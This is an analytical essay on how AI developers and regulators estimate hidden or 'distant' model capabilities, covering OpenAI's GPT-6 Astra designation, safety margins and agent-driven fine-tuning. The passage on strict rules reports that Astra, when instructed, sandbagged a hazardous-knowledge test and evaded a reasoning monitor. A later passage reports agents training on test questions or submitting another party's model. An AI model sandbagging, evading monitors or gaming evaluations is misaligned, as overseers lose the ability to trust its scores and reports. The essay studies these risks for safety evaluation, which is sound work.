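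OpenAI has also changed how it decides whether to release a model or develop it further. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, scored each model's risk before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or lower. It planned to test both the ordinary model and versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse.

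In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reduced the capability levels to two, High and Critical. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The 2025 version asks evaluators to approximate what the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract, using the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It no longer generally expects them to fine-tune the model for misuse. That depends on the access people will have, so OpenAI does it if it plans to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, quotes OpenAI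 as saying it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. A score just under a threshold should therefore not reassure anyone, but OpenAI does not quantify the remaining uncertainty.

Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its evaluations. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company's early-warning evaluations are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. In 2024, it aimed to repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the 2025 revision, it described alert thresholds intended to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of evaluations. It also committed to testing models with scaffolding and other additions, to reflect the systems people are likely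 to build with them.

### Legal definitions

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 included distant capabilities in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered large, general models that exhibited, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability. Refusing to answer questions about biological threats would not alone have excluded gpt-oss.

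The order did not define "easily". A few hours of fine-tuning with public data would presumably count, and a million-dollar project by specialists might not. The lack of a definition had little practical effect, because the order's interim reporting duties depended on how much computation a developer used in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In its voluntary draft guidance on managing misuse risk, the US standards institute, NIST, advised developers to begin with threat profiles, each describing who might misuse a model and how. It also advised them to estimate a planned model's capabilities from those of similar existing models. A developer who starts from a threat profile has to say who would modify the model, which the order did not specify.

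The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, completed in July 2025, has the most detailed elicitation duties in this group. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. The methods the Code suggests include fine-tuning the model and giving it tools, scaffolds and more computation when it answers. At a minimum, the elicitation should match what relevant misusers could carry out and how signatories expect people to use the model. Signatories must also keep a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for under-elicitation in the tests.

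The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Almost all the fine-tuning that evaluators worry about would use far less.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act accounts for modification mainly by counting the computation used for it. The Act covers a model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a new report before releasing a substantially modified version. Large developers must also explain how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but the Act does not specify how hard they must try to elicit a capability.

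The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 came closer to a rule about distance. It required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could increase the risk of critical harm by modifying a model, running it with more computing resources or combining it with other software. Later amendments made the Act much more like California's law.

The companies' own definitions therefore still matter a great deal. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet the California law and the EU code. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of those practices.

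| Text | Whose effort | Access | Budget | Period | Fine-tuning | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR guidelines | Anyone likely to enhance the model, including thieves and employees | Prompts and tools, or the weights if people could get them | "Moderate" effort | At least until the next evaluation | Yes, for basic agent skills | No fixed figure; evaluators declare it sufficient |
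| UK AISI protocol | Attackers with different skills | Prompts, tools and scaffolds | Depends on the attacker | No fixed period | Not among the methods named | No figure |
| Anthropic policy, 2024–25 | Realistic attackers | The weights, since theft is possible | What such attackers could afford | Until the next full assessment | Yes, at least for basic skills and fewer refusals | "Sufficiently far away", plus an informal forecast |
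| OpenAI framework, 2025 | The adversary in the threat model | Depends on how OpenAI releases the model | Best scaffolds and settings available | The time of the test | If OpenAI will release the weights | Score is a lower bound; no figure |
| Google DeepMind framework, 2025 | People likely to build systems with the model | Scaffolds and other additions | No figure | Until the next evaluation | No set requirement | An alert before the critical level |
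| Executive Order 14110 | Anyone | Any | Enough for an "easy" modification | No fixed period | Counts if easy | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Relevant misusers and expected users | Matches theirs | Matches theirs | The model's whole life | Among the suggested methods | Required; no figure |

Nearly every text identifies an actor, at least roughly, but none states how much money the actor can spend. Two evaluators could therefore follow the same text and disagree about whether a capability that costs $100,000 to elicit is within that actor's reach.

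### When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical capability

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework before it had complete evidence. A few days of internal tests had shown large advances in the hacking skills of the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level.

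A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. Zero-day exploits attack flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about. Alternatively, the model can devise and carry out complete, novel attacks on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. The definition excludes human guidance but sets no limit on tokens, attempts or the quality of the scaffold.

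*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August, OpenAI tightened its security controls, began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but largely because of July's attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

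On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went from "cannot rule out" to saying that the company believed Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training, so OpenAI assembled a set of 20 more recent flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

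This is strong evidence that Astra can develop new exploits for difficult targets. The published examples cover fewer targets than the phrase "many" critical systems suggests, so the designation still depends partly on OpenAI's judgement. In August, by contrast, OpenAI did not yet know how far Astra was from the threshold, and it chose to act as though Astra might already have reached it.

A "cannot rule out" standard shifts the burden of proof. Suppose the threshold is 20 flaws and a model finds 14, but in one-fifth of comparable cases, better elicitation has added 6 or more. A developer who waits for proof adds no safeguards, because nobody has seen the model reach 20. A developer who acts unless the chance of crossing the threshold is below 5% does add them. To avoid adding them, the second developer would need better evidence about how much elicitation could raise the score, perhaps by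 giving another team a month to try. Weak elicitation makes it easier for the first developer to avoid safeguards, because it keeps the proof from appearing, but harder for the second, because it leaves the uncertainty large.

The 5% is a choice, and it should depend on the stakes. If safeguards cost C and would prevent an expected harm H in the event that the model has the capability, they are worth adding when the probability p satisfies

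p × H > C

If H is 100 times C, the developer should act at any probability above 1%. By definition, a Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so a low cutoff is easy to defend.

Some cutoff is still necessary, because "cannot rule out", taken literally, would apply to nearly every capable model. Barnett and Thiergart are right that current tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. When OpenAI assessed earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level, it accepted some remaining doubt. It has not published how much doubt it will accept, so outsiders cannot check whether it applied the same standard to both models.

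Anthropic had used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards although it had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Its policy at the time provided for a follow-up assessment, alongside the upgrade, to confirm that the model did not need even stronger safeguards. In both cases, the company could act within days because it could later relax the safeguards if further tests were reassuring.

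### Elicitation in Astra's system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes its test results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. OpenAI varied the scaffolding and prompts where relevant, but warns that fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal greater capabilities.

Refusals had a large effect on the biology scores. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below OpenAI's guideline threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted the 16 refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90%. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested Astra, instead excluded refused questions from its own scores. On OpenAI's test, that method would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or about 86%. Either correction puts Astra above the threshold, so the uncorrected score alone would mislead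 readers.

Counting refusals as successes gives an upper limit on how much refusals lowered a model's score, but it doesn't account for a poor scaffold or too few tokens. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra for several of the tests linked to the Critical level in biology, and the results were mixed. On one measure of predicting protein function, where higher is better, the helpful-only model scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. Removing refusals does not guarantee a model's best performance, and OpenAI sensibly reports the higher of the two scores.

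OpenAI weighed uncertainty differently across its decisions about biology. As a precaution, it treated Astra as High, while noting that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. It concluded that Astra did not need the stricter Critical treatment because the model had not crossed a threshold on any of the four current tests. The closest result was 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600, on a test of predicting how well modified virus shells package their contents. OpenAI does not say how much of that gap is a safety margin, and it describes the thresholds as preliminary.

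One retired test shows why evaluators should check why a model failed. Astra scored 0% at identifying which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Exactly one candidate was always correct, though the model was not told this, so picking one at random would succeed about 20% of the time. Astra's score may therefore reflect its approach to the task more than its knowledge of proteins. In METR's scheme, that would be a reason to read the transcripts before calling the failure real. OpenAI read them and found a separate flaw, a label in the test environment that had let some earlier versions of the model infer the number of correct answers.

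In its cyber tests, OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each ExploitBench task and full credit if any attempt achieved the final goal. Like any pass@k score, the result applies to an attacker who can practise in private.

OpenAI has since moved some of the decision away from thresholds. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new requirements for safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to customers. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, so a distant capability may matter at one stage but not at another.

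### How strict should the rule be?

Supporters of strict worst-case rules can point out that evaluators have weeks while attackers may have years, and that a model might hide a skill. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. These results are not evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to. But a developer who relies on a low score still needs to allow for that possibility, which isn't necessary after seeing a model build a working exploit.

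The main complaint about such rules is that they count capabilities no realistic actor could reach. An internal red team may have unlimited tokens, advice from the people who trained the model, and a version of it that doesn't refuse requests, a combination no customer has. Without some limit on the effort used to elicit a capability, the strictest rule would cover almost every large network.

Overestimates also delay defenders' work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work at first, including defensive security work, and limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

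Much of this complaint is about using one score for several decisions. When a company decides how well to protect its weights, it should test a helpful-only model with the best tools, because a thief could remove the refusals. That test overestimates what an ordinary customer could get. To estimate that, the company should test the model with its safeguards on, against people trying to get around them. OpenAI measured both for Astra. It designated the model Critical based on tests with special access, and separately found that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests.

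Developers should also be stricter when they can't correct a mistake. Redwood Research suggests forecasting improvements in elicitation, which would help a company plan for realistic attackers while it keeps the model on its own servers. Before releasing the weights, the company has to consider what anyone might do with them in the years ahead, using tools that don't exist yet.

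## Does the line stay where an evaluation put it?

The distance to a capability can shrink after an evaluation even though the model's weights stay the same. When researchers publish a better method, it raises S(b), the highest score an actor can obtain for a budget b, for everyone who reads about it. When computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more attempts or more training. When a developer releases the weights, or someone steals them, people who could previously only prompt the model can also fine-tune it. Other AI systems can take over elicitation work that used to need a skilled engineer.

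These changes reduce different costs. Suppose that bringing out a capability takes $70,000 in engineers' time and $30,000 in computing. If the price of computing halves, the total falls from $100,000 to $85,000. If an AI agent then does the engineers' work for $5,000, the total falls to $20,000, and a person who has never trained a model can attempt it. But if the work includes fine-tuning and the developer doesn't offer that service, nobody outside the company can do it at any price without the weights.

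Cheaper computing matters most for tasks that people can retry. If a model succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, halving the price would let the same budget cover 278 independent attempts instead of 139, raising the chance of at least one success from 50% to 75%.

### Compute-equivalent gain

To plan for better methods, a developer has to compare improvements on very different tests. Ten points on a mathematics exam may be a larger advance than ten points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training computation to raise the score by as much as the enhancement did:

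compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the computation a similar model would need to reach the same score without the enhancement.

In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model proposed 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it chose the best. Together they outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much computation, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26. The table gives this and other examples.

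| Enhancement | Type of test | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Language understanding | Over 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
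| Reasoning step by step | Many benchmarks | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold | Short programming tasks | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | School mathematics | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more organisations could therefore afford to enhance such a model than the few that could train one.

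The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other researchers' papers, and those researchers may have chosen tests that favored their methods. Some of the large models in the comparisons were also trained too little for their size, which inflates the gain. The measure breaks down if extra training barely improves a score. For one mathematics model, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of these extrapolated figures implausibly high. The measure also means little for tasks that no model can attempt without a scaffold, including many current tests of hacking skill.

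These figures also reflect what was possible in 2023. Developers now routinely train models to reason at length and use tools, so a test of a current model already includes much of that gain. METR, for instance, gained only 8 points from its own work on an already trained GPT-4. A developer should therefore not assume that every new model still has a factor of 5 or 20 to gain.

### A margin of twenty

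A developer can set a safety margin by multiplying the compute-equivalent gain by the growth in effective compute between tests. If it retests its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, as Anthropic originally promised to do, and expects enhancements to be worth a further factor of 5 before the next test, the margin has to cover a factor of 4 × 5 = 20.

She still has to convert that factor into a score. Suppose that, in the invented software test, a model finds 10 more flaws in 100 programs for each tenfold rise in effective compute. A factor of 20 then adds 10 × log₁₀ 20, or about 13 flaws. If the capability threshold is 20 flaws, she should add safeguards once a model finds 7.

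The fourfold rise applies to the models she trains next. For a model with fixed weights, only the factor of 5 applies, which corresponds to about 7 flaws, so she could wait until the model finds 13. However, it may stay in use for several testing intervals, and people may discover more than one enhancement in that time.

Multiplying 4 by 5 assumes that the two improvements are separate and that neither changes how much the other is worth. Effective compute already includes better methods, so if she counts a new fine-tuning technique towards the fourfold rise, she shouldn't count it again. Enhancements can also overlap. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining several enhancements for the same task gives much less than the product of their separate gains, although they had too little data to test this. When researchers added six techniques to the programming model AlphaCode, the combined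 gain was only about sixfold. It would have been 64-fold if each technique had independently doubled the effective computation.

The product can also be too low. Step-by-step reasoning helps larger models more than smaller ones, and small models struggled to learn to use tools. An enhancement worth a factor of 5 for today's model might be worth 10 for a model with four times the effective compute, so the margin would have to cover a factor of 40 rather than 20. Gains also vary a great deal between subjects, so a figure from school mathematics is a poor guide to gains in hacking or laboratory work.

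### Predicting when a skill will appear

The conversion from compute to flaws relied on a known slope. There is no slope to measure if every model so far scores at chance, as often happens shortly before a skill emerges. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) looked for a way to forecast when a later, larger model would acquire such a skill.

They described emergence with a line that is flat at first and then bends upwards:

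score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss on its original training text, which falls as models improve. B is roughly the score a model gets by guessing, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and A is the slope after that. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task moved the bend towards weaker models, and that more examples moved it further. They modelled this shift as

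E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants that they fitted to the data. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, then used the formula to estimate where the bend would be for a model that had only a few worked examples in its prompt.

To test the method, the researchers fitted it to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model that scored close to chance, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics and another of academic subjects, they could forecast emergence from models trained with about a quarter of the computation it required. On two language tests, they needed models trained with about half. Forecasting emergence two to four times ahead in training computation is useful to a developer who retests after each fourfold increase, but it is well short of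 a 20-fold margin.

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 units of loss of the true point, which is a sizable error. In a separate experiment with Llama 2, they estimated that a difficult programming skill would emerge about 0.15 units beyond the largest model. That model had 70 billion parameters, and they estimated that the skill would require roughly 325 billion, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No model of that size existed to check the forecast against. They also warned that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

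The method links two meanings of a distant capability for a developer. If today's model shows a skill after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, someone with fine-tuning access may be able to use it now, and a somewhat larger model may show it when prompted. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a latent skill or speeds up the learning of a new one, but the forecast doesn't depend on the answer.

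*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts of when a skill will emerge in individual training runs, based on internal changes that precede the skill. The skill emerged within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs in one new setting and 9 of 10 in another. The researchers also built a setting where one such change was useful for another reason. There, relying on that change alone gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the skill could not develop. A rule that also used other parts of the mechanism avoided these errors. The method is so far limited to small models and skills whose precursors researchers already know, and no comparable list of precursors exists for dangerous capabilities.

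### Eight hours of computing after release

A developer who releases weights also has to consider what people will do with the model after she has tested it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an open-weight model's hacking skill with eight hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker had no help from human experts or stronger models.

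The original agent, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 58% of a set of hacking exercises for high-school students with one attempt at each. Within the budget, Wei and colleagues improved on that by more than 40%. They gave the agent more attempts and longer runs, had the model revise its prompts after its own failures, fine-tuned it on its own successes, and had it redesign its scaffolding. When the attacker could restart the task, revising the prompt was the most effective method, ahead of simple repetition.

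Part of this gain comes from comparing an original score based on one attempt with best results that allow several. The test also used only 36 exercises, all fairly easy. The improvement was smaller in what Wei and colleagues call *stateful* environments, where the target keeps a record of earlier attempts, as a login system does when it locks an account after repeated failures. An attacker there has to improve the agent in advance, which takes more computing.

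Even so, a real attacker could spend far more than $36, use other people's tools and data, and adopt methods published later. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and the length of runs until scores stop rising, and that they show they have done so. A developer who follows this advice will have a better estimate of what users can do at release, but the estimate won't account for improvements invented later.

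Fine-tuning the model on just 33 of its own successful solutions improved its results on new exercises. Nobody had to write those solutions, because the model's attempts could be checked against the exercises. The lack of expert demonstrations is therefore a weaker barrier in hacking than in fields where someone has to judge each answer.

### Models that build their own scaffolding

By 2026, several research groups had automated the improvement of scaffolding, the software around a model. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent examines records of its failures, proposes small changes to its scaffolding, and keeps the changes that pass further tests. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the agent succeeded more often with the final scaffolding than with the original on tasks it had not used in this process. The largest relative gain was 132%.

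Gains are usually smaller when the original harness is already good. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports improvements of 9.0 to 10.0 points on three agent benchmarks. *MemoHarness* (2026) raised success on financial tasks from 60% to 77%, but added only 7 points on a programming test where the model already scored 90%.

An automatic search can also fit the scaffold too closely to the tasks used in the search. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes how such systems add shortcuts that raise scores on those tasks but fail elsewhere, or attribute the model's reasoning mistakes to a missing tool. An evaluator therefore needs new tasks to check whether the agent has become more capable in general. The close fit may not matter to an attacker who has one target and can practise on a copy of it.

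There may be a limit to what scaffolding can add. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) sets out to test whether automatic changes to a harness remove failures in how an agent works but leave failures of content, which require training. This resembles METR's distinction between spurious and real failures. If the hypothesis is correct, an automatic search could help evaluators estimate how much of a low score is due to their own software.

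### Agents that train other models

Fine-tuning used to require more specialist knowledge than writing a prompt. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do the fine-tuning themselves. They gave each agent a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, but no training data or starter code. The agent had to find data, write the training program and submit a trained model.

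Claude Opus 4.6 did best, raising the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' instruction-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the base models to use the right format, since adding worked examples to the prompt was enough to raise the average to 18.1%. But the agents were improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached only 9.9%, and the abstract of *PostTrainBench* for ICML 2026 gives 27.9% for the best agent.

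Averages may also understate the risk, because someone seeking a dangerous capability doesn't need a model that is good at everything. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 raised the same base model's score on a programming test from 0% to 37.3%. The run took just over nine hours and cost $4.62 in agent fees, plus less than $30 for computing.

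The agents were worse at changing strategy. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, examined 1,338 of these runs and found that agents switched training strategy between one training run and the next only 2.1% of the time. In a separate experiment, the agent adopted all 22 practical adjustments suggested by an assistant that reviewed its work, but none of the 21 suggested changes of strategy. When a person told the agent once, partway through, to switch strategy, the final score improved by up to 17.44 points compared with letting the agent continue alone. So in early 2026, a person with some knowledge of training could still get much more out of these agents than a novice could.

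Later results are stronger. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap between one base model and its official version. In *Athanor* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a 4-billion-parameter base model and let them share their results. After 104 hours, the agents had produced a model that matched the official version on both the tests they were working towards and a second set they did not know existed.

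| Agents and tests | Base model | After the agents' training | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, average of four base models (Rank and colleagues) | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one base model (*TrainExplorer*) | 4.5 | 36.5 | 44.8 |
| Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, known tests (Zhou and colleagues) | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, hidden tests (Zhou and colleagues) | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

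Better agents explain only part of the difference between the first row and the last two. The Claude Opus 5.5 team had 32 processors, or about 3,300 processor-hours, compared with ten for each of the earlier runs. Zhou and colleagues also supplied working starter code and tools that handled most of the engineering. The agents could not consult a stronger model, but much of the public data they trained on came from stronger models. Even with these resources, the project cost about $12,000, which many individuals could afford.

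None of these experiments involved a dangerous capability. They used small models, skills with plentiful public data and tests that a computer could score. Agents would probably find it harder to train a model for laboratory work, where good data are scarce and errors are hard to detect. Zhou and colleagues found that agents rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had trained. An evaluator who delegates elicitation to an agent therefore has to check that the score is genuine.

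Automated elicitation makes the boundary between proximate and distant capabilities depend on what people can ask an agent to do. If a model can write the scaffold it needs when a user asks for a result, the capability is close to proximate for her because she does no extra work, even if the run is long and expensive. A closed model can't retrain itself unless its developer allows it, but it can help someone fine-tune an open one. An older open-weight model may therefore become more dangerous each time a better agent appears, unless the agent's developer can recognise and block requests for this kind of help. Evaluators can use the same agents before a release, which should reduce the elicitation gap at that point, but they can't test with agents built later.

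### Periodic retesting and irreversible release

Redwood Research proposes handling changing methods by treating a deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions hardly change. The developer tests the model for current conditions and repeats the test as scaffolding and training methods improve. Its testers don't have to outdo every researcher in the world, because attackers who do no research of their own rely mostly on published methods, which the testers can read too.

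This works if the distance shrinks slowly relative to how often the developer tests the model. Suppose better methods add one flaw a month to the invented model's score, and the developer retests every three months and needs a month to respond. A margin of four flaws is then enough. METR's small gains on GPT-4 and *AutoSaddler*'s gain of roughly ten points support the view that a well-trained model in a good harness usually improves gradually.

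Some improvements are sudden, though. Two settings changes nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games, a jump that would exceed most margins based on a monthly trend. A developer can reduce this risk by retesting on fixed dates and whenever an important new method or agent appears. The developer can also monitor how customers use the model, which Davidson and colleagues think could reduce the need for a large margin. But a customer who discovers a powerful method may keep it secret, and the developer might learn of it only after someone has caused harm.

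If the model runs only on her own servers, she can then restrict it. Redwood Research's argument depends on that condition, which no longer holds if someone steals the weights, and she may not know about the theft. A thief also keeps the weights after the company has retired the model and stopped testing it.

Nobody can withdraw public weights, so a margin for an open release would have to cover every later enhancement. Davidson and colleagues could not say whether the total gain from enhancements has a ceiling. If each year's enhancements gave a factor of 5 and did not overlap, the total after three years would be a factor of 125. At 10 flaws for each tenfold rise, the model would find about 21 more flaws. The threshold is 20, so a model that found none at release could still cross it.

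Supporters of open release can reply that an old model matters less as better ones become freely available. Even if its capabilities grow, it may add little to what an attacker could get elsewhere, so the margin only has to last until other models overtake it. This is a good argument for a single release but a weaker one for a general policy. Each developer could justify a release by pointing to models that others have released or soon will, and the small risks would accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues warned.

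Developers could estimate the margin better by retesting older open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, scored zero on simulated network attacks without hints in 2025, even after specialised training. A team could repeat those tests on the same weights and the same budget, using the scaffolds and training agents of late 2026. Any increase in the score would show how much the distance had shrunk in a little over a year.
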